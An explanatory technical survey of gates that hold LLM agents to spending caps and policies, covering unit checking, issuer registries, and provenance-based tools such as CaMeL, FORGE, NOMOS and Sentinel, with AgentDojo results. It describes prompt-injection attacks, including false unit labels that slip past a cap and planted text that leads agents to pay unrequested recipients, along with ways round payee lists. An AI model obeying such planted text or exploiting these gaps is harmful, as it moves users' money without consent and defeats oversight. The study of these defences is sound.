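### Why the size of a unit doesn't matter

Kennedy proved that a program that follows these rules behaves the same way under any change of scale. Take a function $f$ that squares a number in any unit. One kilogram is about 2.2 pounds, so converting an input from kilograms to pounds multiplies it by $k = 2.2$, and the theorem says that

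$$f(kx) = k^2 f(x)$$

For 3 kilograms, $f$ returns 9. For the same weight in pounds, 6.6, it returns 43.56, which is $2.2^2 \times 9$.

A gate outputs only yes or no, so its output has no unit to rescale. If the company converts every dollar amount to cents, including the cap, the gate's outputs stay the same.

The theorem holds only if the conversion factor is positive, because multiplying by a negative number would reverse a comparison. The units must also differ only by a factor, which rules out converting between Celsius and Fahrenheit, whose zeros differ. All amounts in a unit must change together. Finally, the program can't contain operations that replace a unit without converting the number, though some languages offer them.

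The second and third type rules explain why a fixed cap needs a unit of its own. The constant 5,000,000 has no unit, so a program can't compare it with a dollar amount until somebody multiplies it by one dollar. Engineers can't avoid this by writing a gate $G$ that accepts an amount in any unit. For such a gate, the theorem gives

$$G(kx) = G(x) \quad \text{for every } k > 0$$

so it would return the same answer for 200,000 and for 20 million. It could tell a positive amount from a negative one, but it couldn't enforce a cap unless somebody also supplied the cap as an amount in the same unit.

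### A false label at the point of entry

The theorem covers changes in which the number and its unit change together. An attacker who gives the treasury a false unit changes only the unit. Suppose a report gives exposure to A as 20,000,000 dollars, and the attacker changes "dollars" to "cents". The checker converts 20,000,000 cents to 200,000 dollars, and the purchase passes. Every step follows Kennedy's rules. A gate that ignored units would have compared 20,000,000 with 5,000,000 and blocked the purchase, so in this case the automatic conversion makes the attack possible.

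Let $n$ be the number in the report, $u$ the true size of its unit in dollars and $u'$ the size that the label gives. The gate checks that $n u'$ is at most 5 million, so real exposure, $n u$, can reach

$$5{,}000{,}000 \times \frac{u}{u'}$$

The rules guarantee that the program uses $u'$ consistently. They place no limit on how far $u'$ can be from $u$.

An attacker might reach the label in several places. One is a field description, like those AWS's models use to interpret each variable. Anyone who can edit it can change how the models read every later document. Another is a column heading in a table. Deleting "thousands of" from "in thousands of dollars" divides every amount in the column by 1,000.

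A unit check cannot tell whether a token's declared number of decimals is true. Ethereum tokens record balances as whole numbers, and the token's own contract can declare how many digits come after the decimal point. A recorded balance of 20,000,000,000,000 means 20 million tokens with six decimals but only 200,000 with eight. Trail of Bits shows code from a project called CAP Labs that gets this figure from the token's contract, whose author chose it. Its auditors found that the code passed the number of decimals to a function that expected an amount of tokens. A unit check can catch that mistake even if the declared figure is false.

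A unit check can miss an error even when every unit is correct, because different quantities can have the same unit. Torque and work, for example, have the same base units, and *Torque not Work, Representing Kinds of Quantities* proposes types that keep such quantities apart. In the treasury, a dollar of A's debt and a dollar of B's debt have the same unit, so a unit check lets a program add B's debt to the exposure for A.

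### What unit checkers have found

*Incremental units-of-measure verification* (Danish, Orchard and Rice, 2024) describes a unit checker for Fortran, a language common in scientific computing. Programmers state the units of some variables in comments, and the tool works out the rest by solving equations taken from the code. The researchers tried it on three parts of a weather model of over half a million lines.

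In an 82-line air-chemistry component with 18 labels, the tool found a conversion from grams to micrograms that multiplied by $10^{-6}$ instead of $10^6$, making the result too small by a factor of a trillion. In a 127-line ocean component with 25 labels, it found a contradiction in a wind-speed calculation. In a 693-line component with 28 labels, it flagged the mixing of a change in kelvin with a change in degrees Celsius, which is harmless because the two units are the same size.

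These results show that the method finds real errors in mature code, but not how common such errors are. Danish and colleagues chose files whose comments already described many of the units, and filled the gaps from textbooks and papers. They say that documentation for most scientific programs is incomplete or missing.

Labelling variables with their units takes effort. *Guiding user annotations for units-of-measure verification* (2020) reports about 1,000 variables in scientific programs of 10,000 lines. In a set of small programs, working out units automatically reduced the number of labels people had to write by about 80%. If the reduction is the same in large programs, people would still have to write about 200 labels for a 10,000-line program.

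People also get many labels wrong. In *Assessing the Type Annotation Burden* (2018), Ore, Elbaum and colleagues asked 71 programmers to choose units for variables in robotics code. They were right 51% of the time, and each correct label took an average of 136 seconds. A correct suggestion raised accuracy to 73%, and a wrong one lowered it to 28%. The participants hadn't seen the code before, and three quarters had less than a year's experience with robots or similar systems, so a program's own developers would probably do better. But an employee confirming a language model's suggested unit for an unfamiliar report is in much the same position as the participants. A follow-up with 97 developers, *An Empirical Study on Type Annotations*, found that showing three suggestions kept the benefit of a correct suggestion and avoided the harm of a single wrong one.

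### Checkers that use a language model

*Towards Finding Accounting Errors in Smart Contracts* (Zhang, 2024) presents ScType, a checker that tracks each variable's currency, scaling factor and financial meaning, such as debt or interest. Users label a few variables, and ScType infers the rest.

Zhang describes this labelling as limited and usually easy. In a later paper, *Detecting Bugs with Substantial Monetary Consequences by LLM and Rule-based Reasoning* (Zhang and Zhang, 2024), he and his co-author call it extensive and say that it often requires a deep understanding of the code. Their system, ABAuditor, uses GPT-3.5 for the labelling and 119 fixed rules for the checking. Under one rule, deducting a fee from a balance gives a balance after fees. Another rule reports an error if the code then deducts the fee again.

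Trail of Bits' *Try our new dimensional analysis Claude plugin* (2026) announced a similar tool. A language model lists the units a project uses, then writes them into the code as comments. The tool tracks the units across functions and reports mismatches.

| Checker | Source of the labels | Bugs found, of those in scope | Bugs out of scope | Share of warnings that were false |
|---|---|---|---|---|
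| ScType | People | 29 of 33 | 24 of 57 | 26% |
| ABAuditor's rules | People | 19 of 21 | 19 of 40 | 27% |
| ABAuditor | GPT-3.5 | 19 of 21 | 19 of 40 | 34% |
| Trail of Bits' plugin | Claude | 93% | Not reported | Not reported |

Out-of-scope bugs matter as much as the high detection rates. ScType found only about half of all 57 accounting bugs. ABAuditor's rules can't detect, for example, a "greater than" sign in place of a "less than" sign, which would turn a cap into a minimum without changing any unit.

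The plugin scored 93%, compared with 50% for a model simply asked to find the bugs. Both figures come from Trail of Bits' own test on problems from unpublished audits, with ten runs per project. The firm says that a bug appears as a mismatch if the model's labels are correct, and that the tool won't find every error.

GPT-3.5 labelled 62 of 82 variables correctly. ABAuditor still found as many bugs as the version with human labels, because most of the wrong labels were on variables unrelated to any bug. An attacker would target the variables that matter. When Zhang and Zhang replaced the variables' names with neutral ones such as "v1", GPT-3.5 labelled only 31.7% correctly, down from 75.6%, and the system found 14 bugs instead of 19. They didn't test misleading names, which might do more harm. Newer models may depend less on names. A fine-tuned GPT-4o mini labelled 71 of the 82 variables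 correctly with the original names.

When a rule reports an error, ABAuditor also shows the model how the error arose and asks whether a label was wrong. If new labels make the error disappear, it drops the warning. This reduced false warnings from 22 to 10 without losing a real bug, so it is a sensible way to save an auditor's time. It would be risky in a gate, since an attacker could plant text that prompts the model to relabel the amount. A gate should block the action when units conflict and leave the correction to a person.

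All of these tools examine code before it runs. A treasury could use them to confirm that the code enforcing its cap handles dollars and cents consistently, but it would still need to check the unit of each amount that arrives while the code is running.

### Checking the label itself

The company can set units in code instead of letting the model choose them. If a bank's data feed always gives balances in cents, engineers can write code that always labels that field "cents", so a planted heading in a document has no effect. This doesn't catch errors in the source itself, however large, such as the pound-seconds supplied for the Mars Climate Orbiter.

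Standard codes prevent a different mistake, in which two people read one abbreviation differently. The Unified Code for Units of Measure (UCUM) assigns machine-readable codes to physical units, and QUDT, a public catalogue of quantities and units, also records conversions between units. For currencies, the international standard ISO 4217 distinguishes US dollars (USD) from Canadian dollars (CAD), which people write with the same symbol. A code doesn't show whether the writer chose the right one. "USD" also doesn't show whether a column is in single dollars or thousands, so the scale needs its own field. Trail of Bits praises Reserve Protocol, a blockchain project, for recording both unit and scale. The project's source code describes a price as units of account per token, with 27 decimal places.

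A plausibility range tests the number. Suppose the gate rejects any bond price below half or above twice the last verified price. If the real price hasn't moved, this catches errors of a factor of 100 or 1,000 but misses those smaller than a factor of two. At 1.4 Canadian dollars to the US dollar, a US dollar price labelled as Canadian would pass, and real exposure could reach \$7 million under a \$5 million cap.

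The range must be based on a verified price. If the gate compares each price with the previous day's, an attacker can halve the price every day and understate it by a factor of 128 after a week. Ranges also work poorly on exposure itself, because a company may properly hold none of A's debt, and \$200,000 is as believable as \$4 million. The limits in Reserve Protocol's comments are far too wide to catch an error like Moonwell's, because they allow a price of up to $10^{18}$ units of account per token.

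Reconciliation compares the records with an independent total. If the company has spent \$20 million on securities and accepts a difference of \$200,000, a position recorded at one hundredth of its value passes only if it is worth less than about \$202,000. Splitting the position doesn't help the attacker, because the total difference stays the same.

Comparing the amount spent with the total holdings can catch a false unit heading only if the two figures come from different sources. If one document gives both, a single false heading can change both by the same factor, and they will still agree. This follows from Kennedy's theorem, since comparing two amounts gives the same answer when both are rescaled together.

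Even an independent total misses errors that cancel out, such as the false label that lists A's bonds under B.

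## Canonical identifiers, protected ontologies and provenance

To catch that false label, the treasury needs a record of each bond's issuer that the attacker can't change. It also has to stop relying on names, because one company can have several. An *alias* is one of several identifiers for the same real thing. A *canonical identifier* is the single identifier that all the aliases map to, and it is issued by an authority outside the model.

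The legal entity identifier (LEI) is already close to a canonical identifier for companies and funds. It is a 20-character code issued by accredited organisations, with one code per legal entity. If an ordinary program uses each bond's official number to look up the issuer's LEI, the spelling of the issuer's name in a document no longer matters.

### What a registry has to provide

Write $t(n)$ for the real thing that a name $n$ refers to, and $r(n)$ for the identifier that the registry returns. In an accurate registry, any two names satisfy

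$$t(n_1) = t(n_2) \iff r(n_1) = r(n_2)$$

Read from left to right, this means that all names for one thing lead to one identifier, so a registry that lists A as four issuers violates it. Read from right to left, it means that different things never share an identifier, so a registry that files A's bonds under B also violates it.

Giving two issuers one identifier does less harm than splitting one issuer over several, provided every issuer has the same $5 million cap. If all of A's names map to one identifier, even one wrongly shared with B, the total recorded under it is at least as large as the real exposure to A, so A stays within $5 million. The false label got around the treasury's cap only because B had no cap. Splitting A's bonds over several identifiers gives each identifier its own cap, as the four names did. A drawback of capping every issuer is that a treasury with $20 million to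 invest would need at least four issuers.

A registry needs five properties, and each blocks a different manipulation:

| Property | What it blocks | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Different things never share an identifier | A false label | A worthless token that passes for ether |
| Every alias leads to the same identifier | Splitting a position across names | TrueUSD's second address |
| The records cover every route to the forbidden effect | An unconstrained route | A swap based on A's securities |
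| The gate refuses anything unlisted | A new alias or a look-alike | A copied payment address |
| Neither the model nor the sources it reads can write to it | Edits that undo the other four | A planted entry that assigns A's bonds to B |

None of this corrects a false unit, unless the registry also records the unit of each amount.

LEIs alone don't have all five properties. If A borrows through three subsidiaries, each properly has its own LEI, so a cap on the whole group also requires a record of which companies belong to the group. LEI records can name a parent company, but not every company reports one.

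Refusing unlisted issuers also creates work, because new ones keep appearing and somebody has to admit them. If the agent that wants to buy a bond can also register its issuer, the refusal gives no protection. A separate person or department should approve each entry using evidence from outside the registry, since Douceur showed how easily an attacker can create many identities and use them to vouch for one another. Approval takes time, so a treasury that needs two days to approve an issuer will miss any offer that expires in one.

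An approved entry can still be false or out of date. If B takes over A, the registry can become wrong within hours, with no attacker involved. Digital signatures let the registry check that an authorised party sent an update and that nobody altered it on the way, but not that the update is correct. An attacker could also resend an old update with a valid signature, so each entry needs a version number and an expiry date. The treasury then has to stop buying whenever entries expire before the authority renews them.

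### Facts that the agent doesn't see

A registry of issuers holds one kind of fact, but many company policies depend on several. In *Policy-Invisible Violations in LLM-Based Agents*, Wu and Gong (2026) describe a user who asks an assistant to share an onboarding folder with a new engineer. The folder temporarily contains a staffing document that only managers and the personnel department may read. The list of files doesn't show this, so the assistant shares everything.

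A program called Sentinel keeps facts about people, documents, projects and groups in a graph that the agent it monitors can't see. When the agent proposes an action, Sentinel translates it into changes to the graph, such as a flow of data from a document to a person. It makes the changes on a temporary copy and checks seven invariants there. One requires every recipient to be active, and another compares a document's permitted audience with the recipient's role. Sentinel then allows the action, blocks it or asks for clarification. It also records which documents the agent has read, so it can block an email because of a file the agent opened several steps earlier.

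Wu and Gong tested five models on 60 requests that would break a policy and 60 that wouldn't, and people reviewed all 600 runs. With no enforcement, the models broke the policy in 286 of 300 risky runs. Putting the general rules in the prompt reduced this to 122, although the models still couldn't see which files or people the rules applied to. Sentinel blocked 267 of the 304 runs that reviewers judged to be violations and wrongly interrupted 5 of 295 others. It asked for clarification in 10 of the 37 violations it didn't block.

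The graph contained every relevant fact in that test, so the errors came from gaps in the invariants. To test the effect of incomplete records, the researchers took a version of the test in which Sentinel caught every violation with the full graph, then removed people and documents at random. With 90% of the entries left, Sentinel caught 87% of violations on average, ranging from 65% to 100% depending on which entries were missing. With half left, it caught 52%. These figures count a request for clarification as a miss, so fewer violations would have gone ahead than the miss rates imply.

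Wu and Gong assume that everybody acts in good faith, but their results suggest what an attacker would target. Removing the best-connected outside contact cut detection by 23.3%, while removing any one of eight other important entries made no difference. Blanking the label for how far information may travel, throughout the graph, reduced detection from 100% to 40%. An average over random gaps therefore overestimates detection when an attacker can choose which entry to change.

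The Sentinel paper leaves open how Sentinel should treat people and documents missing from its graph, but suggests asking for clarification instead of allowing the action by default. Refusing the action would be safer but would block more legitimate work, as it does when a formula has missing facts. Asking a person works only if that person knows the answer, and Wu and Gong warn that people who have to confirm many actions start approving them without thinking.

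Sentinel checks tool calls but not the agent's written replies, so an agent could reveal a confidential figure by answering a question.

### Tools generated from an ontology

Engineers can restrict which tools the model has, instead of checking its calls to existing tools. An *ontology* is a formal list of the kinds of things in a domain, their attributes and their relations. *Ontology-to-tools compilation for executable semantic constraint enforcement in LLM agents* (Zhou, Butler and colleagues, 2026) starts from ontologies for chemistry. One language model turns them into code for a set of tools. A second model reads scientific papers and records what it finds, and it can create or change records only through these tools. The tool for recording a temperature, for example, looks up the unit and checks the number against the ontology before creating a record. If the check fails, the tool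 returns an explanation and the model tries again.

Other tools then link each chemical to its canonical identifier in an existing database. They rank possible matches by comparing names, and a fixed rule picks one.

The researchers tested the system on 30 papers about cage-like molecules, in which people had annotated 6,705 items. About 84% of what it recorded was correct, and it found about 81% of what it should have. It found only 58.2% of the chemicals used in reactions, though everything it recorded for them was correct. Zhou and colleagues think it often skipped uncertain mentions, especially where a paper's naming was inconsistent.

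In a treasury, cautious reading of this kind could break the cap. Suppose a model recognises 58.2% of A's bonds by value, leaves out the rest, and never assigns a bond to the wrong issuer. If the gate counts unrecorded bonds as zero, actual exposure can reach about $8.6 million under a $5 million cap. If the gate instead blocks all purchases while any line of the holdings report is unmatched, the omissions cause delays rather than a breach.

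These figures measure accuracy on honest papers, and the tools would still accept a false value in the right format. Since a language model writes the checking code, people would also have to review that code and lock it against changes before relying on it to enforce a limit. When feedback during a retry shows that a required field is empty, the model may supply a value merely because it passes. However, removing the feedback made the records much less complete.

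The treasury can avoid part of this problem by limiting what its tools accept. A purchase tool that takes only a bond's official number and a dollar amount has no field for the issuer's name, so the model can't enter a false one. Ordinary code looks up the issuer in the registry.

The same approach partly answers the objection that an ontology omits routes nobody foresaw. An agent that can act only through tools generated from the ontology can't enter into a new kind of swap, because it has no tool for one. This also blocks useful new contracts until engineers add them. The protection fails if the agent also has a general-purpose tool such as email, because it could agree to the swap that way. Zhou and colleagues restrict what a model writes to a database, and nobody has yet shown how well their method would restrict payments.

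### Tracking where a value came from

Sometimes the agent has to use a value that no registry contains. *Provenance*, a record of where a value came from, lets a gate treat an address typed by the user differently from one found in a document.

CaMeL separates an agent's plan from the data it reads. In its example, a user asks an agent to send a document to a colleague whose email address is in some meeting notes. One model writes the plan from the user's request alone, so text planted in the notes can't add a step. But an attacker who can edit the notes can replace the address, and the correct plan then sends the document to the attacker. CaMeL therefore records each value's source and who may read it, and a policy can block sending the document to an address that came from the notes. According to Yu, the task completion rate was 77% with CaMeL's main configuration and 84% without CaMeL.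 Across six configurations, the loss ranged from 3 to 32 percentage points.

Palumbo, Choudhary and colleagues (2026), in *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems*, track provenance without changing how the agent plans. Their program, FORGE, records every message, tool call and tool result, and links each one to the earlier events that may have influenced it. People write the policy in Datalog, a language that derives new facts from given ones by fixed rules. For example, an event counts as tainted if it is untrusted input, or if it depends on another tainted event:

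$$\text{Tainted}(e) \Leftarrow \text{DependsOn}(e, e') \wedge \text{Tainted}(e')$$

A similar rule tracks secret data, so the policy can block any message to an outsider that is both tainted and based on that data. Suppose an agent reads a supplier's document containing a planted instruction, opens a confidential file and tries to email somebody outside the company. FORGE traces the email back to both files and blocks it, without having to recognise the instruction as an attack.

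FORGE treats a model's output as dependent on everything in its conversation so far. This is safe, but one untrusted document then taints everything the agent does afterwards. Palumbo and colleagues measured this drawback on the AgentDojo benchmark with GPT-4o by comparing a strict policy, which blocks consequential actions once untrusted content is present, with a finer one that checks whether the user asked for the action and whether its target came from an acceptable source. All four rows below also include a simple defence that repeats the user's request after each set of tool results.

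| Added defence | Attack success rate | Tasks completed, no attack |
|---|---|---|
| None | 14.1% | 83.7% |
| A model preselects the tools | 3.1% | 73.4% |
| FORGE, strict policy | 0.6% | 33.2% |
| FORGE, finer policy | 0.9% | 62.5% |

Each row averages five rounds of 949 attacked runs and 97 ordinary tasks. The agent completed nearly twice as many tasks under the finer policy as under the strict one, and was almost as secure. Some of the attacks still counted as successful were actions that the agent attempted but FORGE blocked. Without these, the attack success rate under the finer policy falls to 0.2%, and the attacks that still worked affected only the agent's final written answer, which FORGE didn't check.

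FORGE's guarantee requires that FORGE intercept every relevant action before it takes effect, and that the facts it receives faithfully describe the events and identities the policy mentions. The second condition covers much of what an attacker would try to change. For example, a rule about "outsiders" depends on a list of insiders, and a rule about "secret" files depends on someone having marked those files as secret.

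A record of origin also can't show that a value is true, so a false entry in the official registry would still pass. Provenance is most useful when the attacker controls a source the policy doesn't trust, such as the meeting notes, but it gives no protection when they control the trusted source.

### A payment gate that checks who named the recipient

NOMOS, the gate Yu describes, combines a simple provenance rule with a list of known payees. It allows a payment only if the user named the recipient or the recipient already appears in the account's transaction history. It also requires new passwords to come from the user and blocks changes the user did not request in their own messages.

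The main test used AgentDojo's banking tasks, with Gemma 4 26B, an open-weight model, as the agent. Each of the 16 tasks was paired with each of nine attack goals and run twice, for 288 attacked runs. Each task also ran three times without an attack, for 48 ordinary runs.

| Defence | Attack success rate | Tasks completed under attack | Tasks completed, no attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 46.5% | 64.9% | 79.2% |
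| Repeating the user's request | 31.9% | 66.0% | 83.3% |
| A model preselects the tools | 11.8% | 49.7% | 58.3% |
| Progent, automatic policies | 5.6% | 52.1% | 62.5% |
| NOMOS | 0.0% | 67.4% | 70.8% |

Under NOMOS, the agent attempted the attacker's call in 122 of the 288 runs, and the gate refused it every time. The attacks therefore had zero successes because the gate blocked them, not because the agent ignored the planted text. Even if the runs were independent, zero successes in 288 would be compatible with a true success rate of about 1%. The runs share tasks and attack goals, so they provide less evidence than independent runs would.

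Progent also checks each call by fixed rules, but in its automatic version a language model writes new rules for every request. Its 16 failures all came from requests that didn't give the recipient's account. Nine involved paying a bill the same way as last month, three involved paying a bill stored in a file, and four involved refunds. Rules based on such a request can't restrict payment to the right account, so the attacker's account passed. NOMOS blocked all 37 attempts to pay the attacker in these tasks, because its rule about recipients doesn't depend on how the user words the request.

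The comparison does not fully test Progent. Yu could run only the automatic version, because the public code includes no hand-written policies. Using a different test setup, Progent's developers report an attack success rate of 1.0% with automatic policies and zero with hand-written ones.

With NOMOS, the number of runs completed in ordinary use fell from 38 of 48 to 34. With only 16 tasks, the 95% confidence interval runs from a loss of 20.8 percentage points to a gain of 2.1, so chance could explain the whole difference. However, the gate blocked two legitimate payments, both in the task with the bill in a file. The correct account appeared only in that file, and a rule about origin can't distinguish it from an account that an attacker put there, so the gate secures that task by blocking payment of the bill altogether.

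### The wrong payee, from the right list

In 8 of the 288 attacked runs, the agent did send money that only the attacker had asked for. The planted text told it to make a payment mentioning a friend's account number, but instead of paying the attacker, the agent paid somebody already in the history, usually that friend. The payments came to $710. AgentDojo didn't count them as successful attacks because the attacker received nothing, but the user still lost control of the money.

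With a second model, Llama 3.3 70B, this happened in 11 of 140 runs and involved $41,250. Four payments of $10,000 went out during a task where the user had only asked a question.

Both relevant rules allowed these payments. The recipient was known, and the rule against unrequested changes treats any payment to a known payee as requested, so its variable represents a weaker condition than the policy's wording. Yu says a proper repair would tie each payment to a request for that specific payment, but hasn't tested one. The treasury's registry would have the same limitation, because correctly identifying an issuer doesn't show that anyone wanted to buy its bonds.

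### Rules that can't work

NOMOS uses a language model to turn a written policy into candidate rules, then checks them with ordinary code before using them. Yu measured the defects on two customer-service policies, one for an airline and one for a shop, but not on the banking policy. Of the candidates, 29 of 79 (36.7%) were defective for the airline and 7 of 53 (13.2%) for the shop. One rule for the shop required the agent to identify the customer before using any tool, including the only tools that could identify a customer. After repairs, a majority vote and the removal of duplicates, 10 airline rules and 5 shop rules remained. In a separate set of candidates with all the checks turned off, 8 of 14 airline rules and 3 of 5 shop rules could never have worked.

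With the checked rules in place, the share of the agent's changes that violated the policy fell from 66.3% (234 of 353) to 2.6% (3 of 116) for the airline, and from 30.8% (188 of 611) to 6.9% (40 of 582) for the shop. These violations were counted using a separate set of hand-written rules, so the figures don't cover policy clauses that this set leaves out. The checks also can't determine whether a rule matches the policy's meaning. One airline rule that survived them wrongly refused cabin changes that the policy allows.

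A gate can fail by reading the wrong field. In AgentDojo's Slack tasks, a rule about unknown recipients looked for a field called "recipient" in tools that had no such field. The rule blocked an action only if it found an unknown recipient, so it never blocked anything. Of 105 attacks, 15 succeeded, all through a rule of this kind. A simple check of the rule's fields against the tool's fields exposed the error.

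The repair reduced successful attacks from 15 to none, but also reduced completion of ordinary Slack tasks from 57.1% to 14.3%, compared with 90.5% with no gate. The repaired rules allow only targets that the user named, and people often ask a Slack assistant to open a link or message a channel that it has to find by reading. Completion of travel tasks fell by only 5 percentage points, because users usually say what they want to book. Refusing unknown targets is therefore practical in a treasury with regular counterparties, but close to useless for an assistant that has to act on what it reads.

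### How much weight the result can bear

Yu lists several reasons for caution. AgentDojo has no written policies, so the researchers wrote their own. They revised the banking policy after seeing ordinary runs fail, so the 70.8% is not a result on unseen tasks. They also wrote the only attack designed with knowledge of the rules. It failed in all 144 runs, though in 7 of them the agent sent money to a known payee. The program is proprietary, so outsiders can inspect the rules but can't rerun the gate.

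The most important gap for this threat model is the transaction history. An attacker who sends the user a small payment may appear in the history as a known payee, and the gate would then allow payments to them. AgentDojo's attackers can edit text in existing records but can't create new ones, so the zero was measured without this attack. Yu suggests restricting the rule by the direction or age of past payments, or asking the user to confirm. If only the account holder could add to the list of payees, the gate wouldn't need the history, but the holder would have to approve every new supplier before the agent could pay it.
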